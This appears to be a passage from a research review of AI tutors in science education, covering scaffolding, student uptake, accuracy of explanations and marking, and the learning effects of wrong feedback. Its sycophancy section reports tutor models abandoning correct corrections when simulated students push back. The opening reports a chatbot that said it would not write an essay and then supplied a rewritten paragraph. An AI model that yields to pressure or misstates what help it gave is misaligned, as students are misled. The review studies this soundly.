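An AI tutor can ask plenty of questions and still do the student's work, or leave the student at the level where they began. A writing teacher saw both problems when trying ChatGPT's study mode for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). The teacher said they were preparing for a high school test on photosynthesis. ChatGPT asked which molecule absorbs light energy, a reasonable start, but moved on to the chemical reactions only when the teacher asked. With an essay, it said it would not write the text, then supplied a rewritten opening paragraph as an "example". It did better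 with a specific mistake, noticing that 0.000084 is not 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ and going through the correction step by step. This was one person's experience.

### How benchmarks score tutoring

Tutoring benchmarks usually give a model part of a conversation and score its next reply. MathDial sorts tutors' messages by type, penalising those that tell the student the answer and rewarding those that focus on the current step or ask the student to justify it. MathTutorBench also penalises revealing the solution, and it scores the quality of the tutor's questions. LearnLM uses a broader list of criteria, including whether the tutor adapts to the student and keeps the amount of information manageable.

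Other language models often do the scoring because having people read thousands of conversations is slow, but Hardy and Kim give a reason to be careful with this. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, and compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the teachers' pupils had improved. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Their ratings matched pupils' progress poorly, and were often higher for teachers whose pupils had gained less. Combining several models made this worse. Judging a whole lesson is harder than checking whether one message contains the answer, so a benchmark score may be reliable for that check and still be a poor measure of learning.

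### A scale from telling to guiding

Neagu and colleagues compared four existing sets of criteria for good tutoring and found that they largely overlapped. By these criteria, a good tutor doesn't reveal the answer, responds to the student's particular mistake, asks a guiding question, gives a small hint instead of a full explanation, and stays on the subject. The researchers turned these points into a scale.

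| Score | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the answer or next result, ignores where the student is, and asks nothing |
| 2 | Mostly explains, with the answer included and a token question at the end |
| 3 | Mixes a hint with part of the answer, or asks a question that makes the answer obvious |
| 4 | Withholds the answer, addresses the student's current step and asks a guiding question |
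| 5 | Picks out the exact error with a short question and leaves all the thinking to the student |

Suppose a student working on the clay problem wrongly assumes that the collision conserves kinetic energy and gets 5 cm. This reply would earn a 1: "The distance is 15 cm. Conservation of momentum gives a speed of 1 m/s, so the kinetic energy is 0.015 J. Set that equal to kq²/r and solve for r." The physics is right, but the student still doesn't know what went wrong. This reply would earn a 5: "Your first line gives the clay and ball 0.045 J just after they stick together. How could you check that?"

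No level on the scale depends on whether the tutor gives less help as the student improves, although that is also part of scaffolding.

### Whether students go along

The researchers' second score is for the student. Uptake is how far a student answers the tutor's questions or tries the step it proposes. On the original scale, a student who simply follows the tutor gets 1, one who partly answers but brings in a question of their own gets 3, and one who rejects the tutor's approach gets 5. Because high numbers there mean low uptake, the researchers converted each score x with

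uptake = (3 − x) / 2,

which runs from +1 for following the tutor to −1 for overriding it.

They applied both scales to nine datasets. Four are benchmarks showing how tutoring should go, and five are records of students using chatbots. In three of those five, the chatbots were instructed to guide students. The paper reports a total of 9,490 chats, although those in its results table add up to 9,098. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each exchange using the earlier conversation as context, and the researchers averaged the scores for each chat.

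| Dataset | Subject | Tutor and student | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | School maths | Human tutor, simulated student | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | School maths | Human tutor, real and simulated students | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | School maths | Human tutor, real student | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | School literacy | Models play both | 3.60 | 0.59 |
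| CoMTA | School maths | Guiding chatbot, real student | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | University English writing | Guiding chatbot, real student | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | University science, engineering and maths | Guiding chatbot, real student | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | University computing | Ordinary chatbot, real student | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | University maths | Ordinary chatbot, real student | 1.41 | −0.07 |

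Uptake was clearly lower in most of the datasets of real chatbot use than in the benchmarks. The exception is CoMTA, which comes from the online learning platform Khan Academy and contains examples its developers selected to show effective use. Only StemChat covers science. It has 422 scored chats, and the paper doesn't separate those on science from those on engineering and mathematics.

StemChat's 0.30 equals 2.4 on the original scale, so a typical student there mostly went along with the tutor while adding questions of their own. The chatbot also averaged only 2.86 for scaffolding, although it was instructed to guide students. That score is low partly because a tutor loses points on this scale for confirming a correct answer, since the confirmation repeats the answer. The researchers note that this happened regularly in real use.

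Real pupils with human tutors averaged 0.76. Comparing them with StemChat's students can't show whether students cooperate more with people than with machines, because the two groups also differed in age, subject and who started the conversation. The pupils were at school, and the tutor started the conversation. In StemChat, university students started it, chose the topic and left when they liked.

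Uptake also doesn't measure effort. A student who replies "I don't know" counts as following the tutor completely, while one who answers and then offers an idea scores lower. The researchers also left out chats with only one exchange, which would include those where a student got a guiding question and never replied. Uptake in real use may therefore be lower than the table shows.

The automatic scores seem good enough for a broad comparison. GPT-5-mini scored the better reply higher in 93.8% of 550 pairs of replies that people had labelled as good or poor scaffolding. Two reviewers of 282 chats agreed with its uptake scores 79% of the time on average, and about 90% for StemChat. Most disagreements were about whether a student had only followed or had also added something, a distinction that matters less for the gap between benchmarks and real use.

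In StemChat, more scaffolding was associated with slightly more uptake (a correlation of 0.20, where 1 would be perfect). Scaffolding might increase uptake, or uptake might lead to more scaffolding, since a tutor can guide for longer when a student keeps answering. A chatbot can also do little to make a student answer. Ignoring a human tutor's question feels rude, and asking for the answer may be embarrassing, but nobody is watching when a student does either with a chatbot.

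Teachers can also try to influence how students use a chatbot. Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, gave 145 computing students different kinds of advice before they used one. Some advice, such as to solve the problem first and then improve the solution with the chatbot, reduced irrelevant questions. Some also led fewer students to paste in the assignment word for word. In a second experiment, 356 adults solved mathematics problems with a chatbot's help. Neither the advice nor tutoring instructions for the chatbot made a statistically significant difference to their scores.

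### Asking for help and asking for the answer

The kind of help a student asks for is a better guide to what they are doing than whether they obey the tutor. In 1981, Nelson-Le Gall distinguished instrumental from executive help-seeking. In instrumental help-seeking, a student asks for just enough help to continue, for example "Does a collision conserve kinetic energy if the objects stick together?" In executive help-seeking, the student hands over the task, as in "What's the closest distance?" A student who ignores a tutor's question can still be seeking instrumental help. In an example from Neagu and colleagues, a tutor asks whether the student remembers how to find one component of a gradient, and the student asks for the general formula instead. This counts as low uptake, but the student may have known exactly what was missing.

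A tutor can't always tell from the wording of a request which kind it is. A first-year student, for example, may never have met a collision in which objects stick together. If the tutor gives the distance, the student won't know where it came from, and if the tutor only asks what the collision conserves, the student can do little except guess. A good tutor would tell this student quite a lot, briefly explaining momentum with a simpler example of two trolleys joining. The tutor would then let the student decide where momentum applies in the clay problem, because the problem is there to practise that decision.

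A student who has solved the whole problem and has an exam in the morning may only want to know whether 15 cm is right. The best reply is probably "Yes". Asking which forms of energy are involved would take time the student could spend on another problem. If the student had slipped by a factor of ten in the last line, the tutor could say which line to check and let the student find the slip, since nobody will point out slips during the exam. But a student who hasn't tried the problem could type the same request, and a full answer would replace their practice.

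Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing guidance isn't necessarily harmful and often happens because the tutor's approach doesn't match the student's goal. A student who has been stuck for hours may reasonably want an answer, and choosing what to ask is part of learning to study independently. The opposing view is that many of these students are avoiding work. Yang, Chen and Schneider (2025), whom Neagu and colleagues cite, found that students in a computing course who wanted to master the material tended to ask a chatbot about concepts, while those who wanted to avoid work tended to ask how to implement the solution. Students were also impatient with guidance before language models existed, as their hint-clicking in rule-based tutoring systems showed.

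The nine datasets don't show which view is right, because the researchers had no record of what the students wanted and did not test what they learned. StemChat's users probably included both kinds of student. To respond differently to each, a tutor would need to know what a student has already tried, how long they have spent and roughly what they understand. Homework platforms that store every attempt already have some of this information. A general chatbot has to ask for it, and a student in a hurry can falsely claim to have tried everything.

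## How accurate the explanations and feedback are

A tutor commenting on a student's work can get four things right or wrong: the final answer, the reasoning behind it, the diagnosis of the student's mistake, and the fit with the level and conventions of the course. In the clay problem, a tutor could correctly give 15 cm but justify using conservation of momentum by saying, falsely, that the collision loses no energy. It could explain the physics correctly but blame a student's answer of 5 cm on an algebra slip, when the student had wrongly assumed that the collision conserves kinetic energy. Or it could get all of this right but teach a class that hasn't learned calculus to derive the electrical potential energy of the two charged balls with an integral.

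Researchers have tested models' final answers far more than their reasoning, their diagnosis of students' mistakes or how well their explanations suit the student. The best models now get nearly all the final answers right, but the results on the other three are less reassuring.

### Final answers

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from researchers in theoretical physics. A leading specialist could do a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone but able to search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web search it got 46. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then found the mistake in the expert's solution.

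These problems are far harder than anything in an undergraduate course, so a first-year question about forces is unlikely to be too hard for the best models. But a student may be using a weaker model. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34 right, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27 and GLM 5.3 got 21. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An expert would have spotted some of the weaker models' mistakes at once. For example, Gemini and GLM took formulas from a paper about five dimensions and used them unchanged in a four-dimensional problem. Each model attempted the set only once under each condition, so a gap of two or three problems means little.

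Much of the apparent shortfall in AI models' scores on undergraduate physics comes from faults in the tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six sets of text-only problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 83% on a sample of 100 undergraduate problems. After the physicists removed 18 faulty questions and corrected the marking, it scored 92% on the other 82. Across all six sets, they traced only 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model and the rest to flawed questions, wrong answer keys or faulty marking. One marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A homework system that compared answers this way would also mark some students' correct answers wrong.

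Chemistry and biology have had less attention. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 2,228 questions based on the Next Generation Science Standards, a widely adopted set of American school standards. They chose mostly models small enough for a school to run itself, which avoids sending students' data to other companies. Seven of the nine got more than 90% right at the first attempt, and the best, OSS 120b, got 98%.

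The two smallest models scored only 78–83%, and chemistry was one of their weaker subjects. When the researchers took the majority verdict over three attempts, Llama 3.1 8b scored 72% on middle school questions about matter and its interactions, 73% on the high school ones, and 77–90% across life science topics. OSS 120b scored 98–100% in all of these areas. A school that picks a small model for privacy or cost should check its accuracy in each subject.

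The test questions limit what the high scores show. A language model wrote the questions, and three others, including OSS 120b, checked them. The researchers dropped any question on which the checkers disagreed, so OSS 120b had already accepted the answer to every question it was later tested on. A former science teacher on the research team reviewed 240 of the questions and found no wrong answers, but none of them included diagrams, graphs or data to interpret.

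### Reasoning and explanations

*Language Models as Science Tutors* (Chevalier, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes TutorEval, an early attempt to grade explanations instead of final answers. Seventeen researchers with teaching experience wrote 834 questions that students might ask about textbook chapters in mathematics, computing, physics, environmental science and the life sciences. For each question, they listed the points a good teacher would make. In one question, a student thinks an equation in the chapter contradicts E = mc². A good answer explains that the equation is correct and that E = mc² holds only for an object at rest. One model's answer received half marks because it stated that the two were consistent but didn't mention that the object must be at rest.

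The question writers graded four models without knowing which was which. They gave GPT-4 92% of the marks for correctness, against 68% for a small model the researchers had trained for the purpose and 49% for Vicuna, an open model of the time. Unlike smaller models, GPT-4 seemed good enough to be useful in teaching.

The gap has since narrowed, at least for school science, where Schroeder and colleagues found that small models scored above 90% on easier questions. TutorEval scored only one reply to one question, so it didn't show how a model responds to a student's own attempt or to a student who disagrees. Researchers have since become interested in both situations.

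Newer models still make reasoning mistakes, and some are hard to spot. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong in at least three of four attempts. In one, a projectile explodes in flight. In all four attempts, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed, but the rule describes a single instant, and the fragments could land at different times. In another problem, about interference of sodium light, the model used a wavelength that the question excluded in all four attempts, but otherwise did the physics correctly. A student who checked the algebra in these solutions would find nothing wrong, because the mistakes are in the starting assumptions.

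Most of these problems were difficult, and a model would probably make mistakes less often on standard coursework. But neither Ansari and colleagues nor Chandra and colleagues graded the model's working, so their scores don't show how often a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Graphs and drawings

Suppose a teacher asks for a graph of a car's velocity as it goes forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses. The line should start above zero, lie flat at zero during the stop and then drop below it. A flat stretch above zero would mean the car was still moving, at a steady speed. To mark the graph, a model has to find the zero line as well as the flat stretch.

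In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) used software to distort correct graphs for this exercise and three others on motion, then asked GPT-5.1 to mark them. One velocity graph had broken and branching lines and no clear zero, but GPT-5.1 gave it 10 out of 10 and wrote that the flat stretch lay on the zero line. The 300 distorted versions of this exercise averaged 8.16 points, and at least 16 got fewer than 6. The researchers selected the velocity graph as an example and did not count how many other marks lacked support.

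GPT-6 Astra marked a separate set of graphs under different instructions, so the study can't show which model is better. It handled one common difficulty well. When a graph of the car's position rose to a narrow peak and fell again, it withheld the four points for stopping. The car's velocity is zero at such a peak, but only for an instant. However, when the researchers informally discussed the broken velocity graph with GPT-6 Astra afterwards, it criticised the unclear zero line but didn't mention the broken and branching lines until they pointed them out.

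Some of the doubtful marks came from the instructions. The marking scheme required a curve to bend by more than 0.05, but the graphs had no numbers on their axes and the model was not given a scale. GPT-6 Astra gave one curve 2.5 of 3 points without explaining the half point. An instruction such as "the line should clearly bend upwards" would have required less guesswork.

All of these graphs were synthetic, and real students' drawings contain other kinds of errors. A good tutor also needs to draw, but few tests cover that. One exception, *OmniPhys* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), contains 15,246 physics questions from Chinese teaching materials and includes tasks in which the model has to produce the diagram itself.

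### Finding the student's mistake

Models mark perfect work more accurately than flawed work. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared marks given by several models and by humans for handwritten physics solutions. Several models were almost exactly right on average for perfect solutions, but every model was much further off for imperfect ones. This makes sense because a model can recognise a perfect solution by its resemblance to the correct one, whereas with a flawed solution it has to find where the student went wrong and decide how many marks the rest deserves. Students who ask a tutor for help usually bring flawed work, so accuracy on perfect solutions is a poor guide to how useful the tutor will be.

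According to *What a difference two years make* (2026), a paper on scoring a handwritten physics exam, a marker must do more than know the physics. The marker must also read what the student actually wrote, distinguish working from abandoned attempts, recognise other valid methods and give partial credit as the teacher intended. The paper also warns that a model may produce a correct solution and mistakenly attribute it to the student. Something similar may have happened with the broken velocity graph, where GPT-5.1 described the motion that the exercise had asked for. Models can also mark correct approaches as wrong, which was among the errors found in 20% of the Olympiad feedback.

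Mistakes are hardest to diagnose when the student's answer is right. A student might say that a heavy ball and a light ball land together because gravity pulls equally hard on both. They do land together if air resistance is negligible, but gravity pulls harder on the heavy ball, which also needs a larger force to accelerate at the same rate. A tutor that checks only the answer would praise the student and leave the misconception uncorrected.

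The evidence on this comes from mathematics. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) uses 20,964 real answers to 15 questions, each answer accompanied by the student's short explanation. In 1.6% of them, the answer was right but the explanation revealed a misconception. Cases this rare are difficult to pick out without false alarms. Of the 3,702 answers used for testing, 61 are of this kind and roughly 2,200 are right for good reasons. A model that caught all 61 but also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound answers would raise about 110 false alarms, so nearly two of every three warnings would be mistaken. The way a teacher sets out the marking criteria also affects accuracy. Small changes in wording altered the tested model's accuracy by about one percentage point, but a redesign of the criteria lowered it by 27.

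### When the student insists

A correct diagnosis doesn't help much if the tutor abandons it when the student objects. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested for it with 360 misconceptions in six subjects, including physics, chemistry and biology. A simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back. The researchers judged whether the tutor's next reply still corrected the misconception, or endorsed or blurred it.

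The student pushed back in one of three ways. In the clay problem, a student with an answer of 5 cm might say, "My notes say energy is always conserved." That is true of total energy, and a good tutor would say so before asking where the kinetic energy went. The student might instead plead with the tutor not to call the answer wrong, or defend it with advanced terms that don't apply at this level. The two models accepted the wrong answer at different points.

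| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Cited notes or another authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to hear that they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Used advanced terms out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Overall, each model gave in about 14% of the time. The combined rate was 17.5% in chemistry, about 13% in physics and 10.4% in biology. Claude's worst result was in chemistry, where it gave in to 30% of arguments that used advanced terms. Chemists describe the same substance at several levels, from what they can see in a beaker to the behaviour of single particles. This may make it easier for a student to shift the argument to the wrong level.

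The true rates may be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude also did the first round of judging, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. The judges disagreed on 530 replies, and the researchers concluded that the tutor had given in on 520 of them. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed, and overturned 10. If that sample was typical, the tutors gave in more than 20% of the time. But the students were simulated, the researchers designed each conversation to push the tutor to give in, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and the version of Claude tested. The study is good evidence that a model can have the right answer and still give it up, but a poor guide to how often this happens in real courses.

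A tutor should consider objections, because a student's notes may follow a convention the model doesn't know about. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a test in which the user says a teaching assistant has looked at some results and thinks something is wrong, without saying what. The scientific evidence hasn't changed, so the model has no reason to reverse its verdict, but it would be sensible to ask what the assistant saw. The test records whether the model changes its position and whether it asks.

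### Knowing the course

Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Education*, compared an AI teaching assistant, ChemTAsk, with human assistants who had taken the same course or an equivalent. They built ChemTAsk for a graduate course in biological chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania and ran it for nine weeks in spring 2024. Students emailed questions, and GPT-4-turbo replied, usually within a couple of minutes, using text retrieved from lecture transcripts and research papers. In a later journal article, Perez, Shimogawa and Chang (2026) call the system TAsk and report 33 participants. Five students sent about two thirds of the 233 recorded questions.

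After the course, five experienced teaching assistants, all co-authors of the study, each answered ten of the students' questions, with 30 minutes for each. People who had passed a graduate course in the subject then rated the human and AI answers without being told which was which. On a five-point scale, ChemTAsk averaged 4.7 for correctness and the human assistants averaged 4.5. For understanding what the student wanted, ChemTAsk averaged 4.5 and the human assistants 4.2. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

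ChemTAsk did best on questions that drew on several fields or asked for ideas. For a final exam question about an experiment on how bacteria survive antibiotics, it outlined a method, while the human assistant couldn't produce a reasonable answer in the time allowed. But the human assistants were more precise and fitted their answers better to the class. When a student asked about fluorescent probes from a lecture, the human assistant could discuss the relevant ones in more detail. For a question about sensors outside cells, ChemTAsk retrieved an unhelpful document and explained something unrelated.

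The ratings probably overstate ChemTAsk's accuracy a little. GPT-4-turbo's formatting was easy to recognise, so some raters may have guessed which answers came from the AI, and tidy answers can seem more authoritative. However, a rater who distrusted AI would have marked it down, and raters did agree less about ChemTAsk's answers than about the humans'. The raters also judged only whether an answer was "generally correct", so an answer with some wrong details could still pass. The course's instructors reported that ChemTAsk's answers sometimes contained significant errors, and it scored only 67.5% on a 40-question multiple-choice test that the researchers wrote. Current models are far better at chemistry than GPT-4-turbo was, but a system like ChemTAsk can still give them the wrong document to work from.

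### Why a 1% error rate still matters

Suppose that an AI tutor makes a mistake in only 1% of its messages. This is an assumed figure, far below the rate in the Olympiad feedback. The chance that any one message is free of mistakes is 0.99, so the chance that a student who reads 200 messages meets at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

If 1% of an AI teaching assistant's messages contain an error, a student who receives 200 messages over a 15-week course, only about 13 a week, would see two errors on average. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would lower the chance of seeing at least one error to 18%, which would still affect about 18 students in a class of 100.

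The calculation assumes that every message is equally likely to be wrong and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Real mistakes tend to cluster. A tutor that has misread a problem may go on misreading it, and a hard topic or an unclear graph probably produces more mistakes than a simple definition does.

Fewer students see a mistake when the mistakes cluster in the same conversations. For example, if the 200 messages come in 50 conversations of four, and the tutor is wrong throughout 1% of the conversations and right throughout the rest, a student's chance of seeing a mistake falls to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The average number of wrong messages per student is still two, but students who see a mistake get at least four wrong messages that support one another.

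If a model misunderstands a homework problem, it may give the same wrong explanation to many of the students who ask about it. Several human assistants are less likely to all make the same mistake. But a lecturer may find a shared mistake easier to spot, because it will appear in many students' homework.

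## What happens when an explanation is wrong

The argument for checking what AI tutors tell students is that tutors sometimes make mistakes, students often miss them, and missed mistakes damage learning, so using a tutor without checks does harm.

Nobody disputes that AI tutors make mistakes, although the rate depends heavily on the task. In a mathematics trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human supervisors found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages that Google's LearnLM drafted. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), a Gemini tutor helping children with programming missed the child's mistake in 371 of the 555 classroom cases that contained one. The dispute is about how such mistakes affect students, and most of the evidence comes from statistics, mathematics and programming, with some from physics.

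### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether students notice a chatbot's errors. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to get certain facts wrong. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems online and could ask the chatbot for help at any time, consult an online textbook or search the web. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

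Learners still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Those who encountered errors averaged 25–30% on the practice problems, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. The researchers conclude that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered people's confidence in their own ability.

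Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That may work for experts, but beginners often know too little to notice a conflict. Others trusted the chatbot over their own judgment, especially when the topic was new to them. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

Practice accuracy fell most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Stevens News doesn't report how large these differences were.

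The 15% figure probably understates how often people noticed an error, because some will have noticed one without pressing the button. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of a marking program, found that 17 of 36 people who took an online survey had left some mistakes unreported. But most of the statistics learners probably missed the planted errors, since their accuracy fell by half. The statistics study was quasi-experimental, so the comparison relies partly on statistical adjustment and not on random assignment alone. Learners also had the chatbot while they solved the practice problems, so their scores measure assisted performance.

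### Engineering students who rejected wrong answers

A study at Duke University, *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), found that students were good at spotting wrong answers. The researchers first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two established tests of physics concepts. The model attempted each question 100 times and could reply only with a letter. It was right in 76% of attempts at 20 mechanics questions and 57% of attempts at 26 questions on electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong letter all 100 times, so a student who asked again to check would have got the same wrong answer.

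The researchers then showed 38 engineering students four of these questions, each with an answer and a brief explanation from GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong.

| Question | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 of 38 |

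Altogether, the students rejected 70 of 76 wrong solutions (92%) and accepted 60 of 76 correct ones (79%). Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions, which is harsher than their data support. They also write in their results that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the counts show the reverse.

Students who used AI more often had lower scores (a correlation of −0.36), which the paper presents as evidence that they were worse at detecting errors. But the score counted all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 incorrect ones were rejections of correct solutions. The correlation may therefore have little to do with failing to detect errors.

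### Why the two results differ

The Duke students had all taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism, whereas many of the statistics learners were new to the material. The Duke students also had to judge every solution. The statistics learners had asked for replies because they needed help, and they had to interrupt their own work if they wanted to question one.

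The multiple-choice format probably helped too, because a student can choose an answer first and then see whether the model chose the same letter. A false statement in an explanation is harder to find, particularly when the explanation introduces a new idea.

Because the studies differed in all these ways, they can't show which difference mattered most. An older experiment suggests that asking students to judge answers isn't enough if they don't know the topic. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), 102 first- and second-year physics students rated answers to three questions. The researchers attributed every answer to ChatGPT, but they had written one sample solution themselves, and all the real ChatGPT answers were flawed. The hardest question was about fluid dynamics, which was unfamiliar to most of the students, and they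 rated a flawed answer to it as highly as the sample solution.

Asking for a verdict can also make students too cautious. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), 20 trainee physics teachers in Uruguay wrote down what they would look for in a valid solution, then tried to calculate the electric field of a charged rod. Each trainee then asked a chatbot for a solution and read it once. All 20 solutions were correct, but nobody accepted one outright. Sixteen leaned towards accepting but wanted to check something first, and four did not accept. One trainee explained that "there are steps it skips that seem important to me".

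The chatbot's solution contained no errors, so their caution doesn't show that they would have found one. Twelve of the 20 had failed to reach a consistent result themselves, and many of these had trouble following the integrals in the solution. They knew they couldn't judge it, which is better than accepting it because it looks professional, but they would have needed help to check it.

Students can be too suspicious and reject correct solutions. The Duke students rejected 21% of the correct solutions in a set where half were wrong. If only one solution in 100 were wrong and students judged in the same way, they would reject about 22 of the 100, and 21 of those would be correct. Students would probably become less suspicious if errors were that rare, but they might then miss a larger share of them.

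Students may also ignore good advice when nobody has asked them to judge it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 attempts by students to solve quiz problems with ChatGPT's help. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong. In 13, they followed a wrong suggestion to a wrong answer. This difference is weak evidence for the researchers' view that students weren't relying on AI too much, because ChatGPT was usually right and students had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The study records only nine attempts in which students ignored a wrong suggestion and answered correctly, fewer than the 13 in which they followed one.

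These studies suggest that students often miss errors when they are new to a topic and busy with a task, and miss far fewer when they know the subject and someone asks them whether an explanation is correct. Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee that they will notice errors, though. The volunteers in the German Physics Olympiad study rarely mentioned the faulty feedback they received.

### How missed errors affect later work

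The study of the marking program gives the clearest evidence on whether missed errors damage learning, because it compared students who noticed a mistake with students who didn't, and tested both afterwards. In a university programming course in 2021, students described in plain English what a piece of code did, and a program marked each description right or wrong. The program was much simpler than a language model and was about 87% accurate. To produce more mistakes, Li, Hsu and colleagues made it mark every answer to certain questions right and every answer to others wrong. Students saw model answers whatever their mark.

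The 65 participants then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions without feedback. Some answered in an interview, where they explained their thinking, and others in an online survey. The table gives the estimated chance of answering these later questions correctly, from a statistical model that adjusted for differences between students and questions.

| First answer | Mark received | Later answer correct (interview) | Later answer correct (survey) |
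|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right | Right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 61.7% | 36.3% |

Marking a wrong answer as right did harm in both the interviews and the survey. Participants then spent less time on the feedback, and many skipped the model answers, which would have shown them their mistake. Even those who spent just as long were less willing to admit that they were wrong. In the survey, people recognised that their answer was wrong about 75% of the time when the program marked it wrong, but only 20% of the time when it marked it right. Those who recognised their mistake despite the incorrect mark had higher odds of answering correctly later, 2.7 times as high in the interviews and 3.5 times as high in the survey.

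Marking a right answer as wrong was less consistently harmful, with a large effect in the survey but no statistically significant effect in the interviews. The researchers suggest that interviewees were less affected because they had to explain their thinking. When interviewees accepted an unfair mark, they generally blamed their wording rather than their understanding of the code.

Wrong feedback also affected stronger students. In the survey, being wrongly told that an answer was right lowered the chance of a correct later answer from 45% to 19% among students expecting an A, and from 24% to 11% among the rest. Both groups' chances fell by more than half, and the stronger students noticed the mistake less often, perhaps because they were more confident in their answers. This differs somewhat from the statistics study, where people with less prior knowledge lost the most, but expecting an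 A isn't the same as already knowing the topic.

Language models also approve faulty work. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested two models on cases where students reached a correct answer in mathematics through a misconception. The better model detected the problem 84% of the time. In the other cases, the students would presumably have received the kind of approval that led programming students to stop reading.

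Model answers can help a student notice a tutor's mistake. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), an AI tutor accepted a student's statement that some code removed every item that wasn't text, when it actually removed the text items. The student noticed the mistake only after the tutor showed some model answers, and called it "expected". Most participants who noticed their tutor make a mistake explained it away like this, whether they believed the tutor was human or AI.

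### When wrong feedback does no damage

The main evidence against the claim that errors damage learning comes from a randomised trial in mathematics. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve problems. Depending on their group, learners received either no feedback or feedback from the model with errors in none, half or all of it. They answered the same questions before and after practising.

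The group with accurate feedback improved significantly, and so did the group whose feedback always contained errors. Both gained more than the group with no feedback. Learners whose feedback always contained errors were more confused and took longer than those without feedback. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong and so thought harder about the problems. The flawed feedback may also have contained some useful steps.

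The researchers report no significant gain for the group that received errors half of the time, though that doesn't prove these learners gained nothing. Mixed feedback is closer to ordinary use than constant errors are, because the learner has to decide each time whether to trust it. Someone who gets wrong feedback every time will soon stop trusting it. If a real tutor is wrong once in 100 replies, a student has even less reason to be on guard.

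*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, cites a 2013 algebra study by Booth and colleagues as evidence that students can understand a concept better if they work on incorrect solutions as well as correct ones. In such lessons, students usually know that there is a mistake and have to find or explain it. But a student who gets a flawed solution from a tutor without warning may copy it into their notes.

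The trial and the research on worked examples show that students can learn from errors they notice. This is consistent with the marking study, which found that errors students miss do harm.

### What the harm adds up to

The original argument also leaves out what students gain from correct replies. Suppose that a tutor that never made a mistake would raise students' accuracy on practice problems by five percentage points. Suppose also that a wrong reply costs about 35 points on the problem concerned, roughly the gap in the statistics study. If a share p of problems meets a wrong reply, the average change compared with having no tutor is

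5 − 35p.

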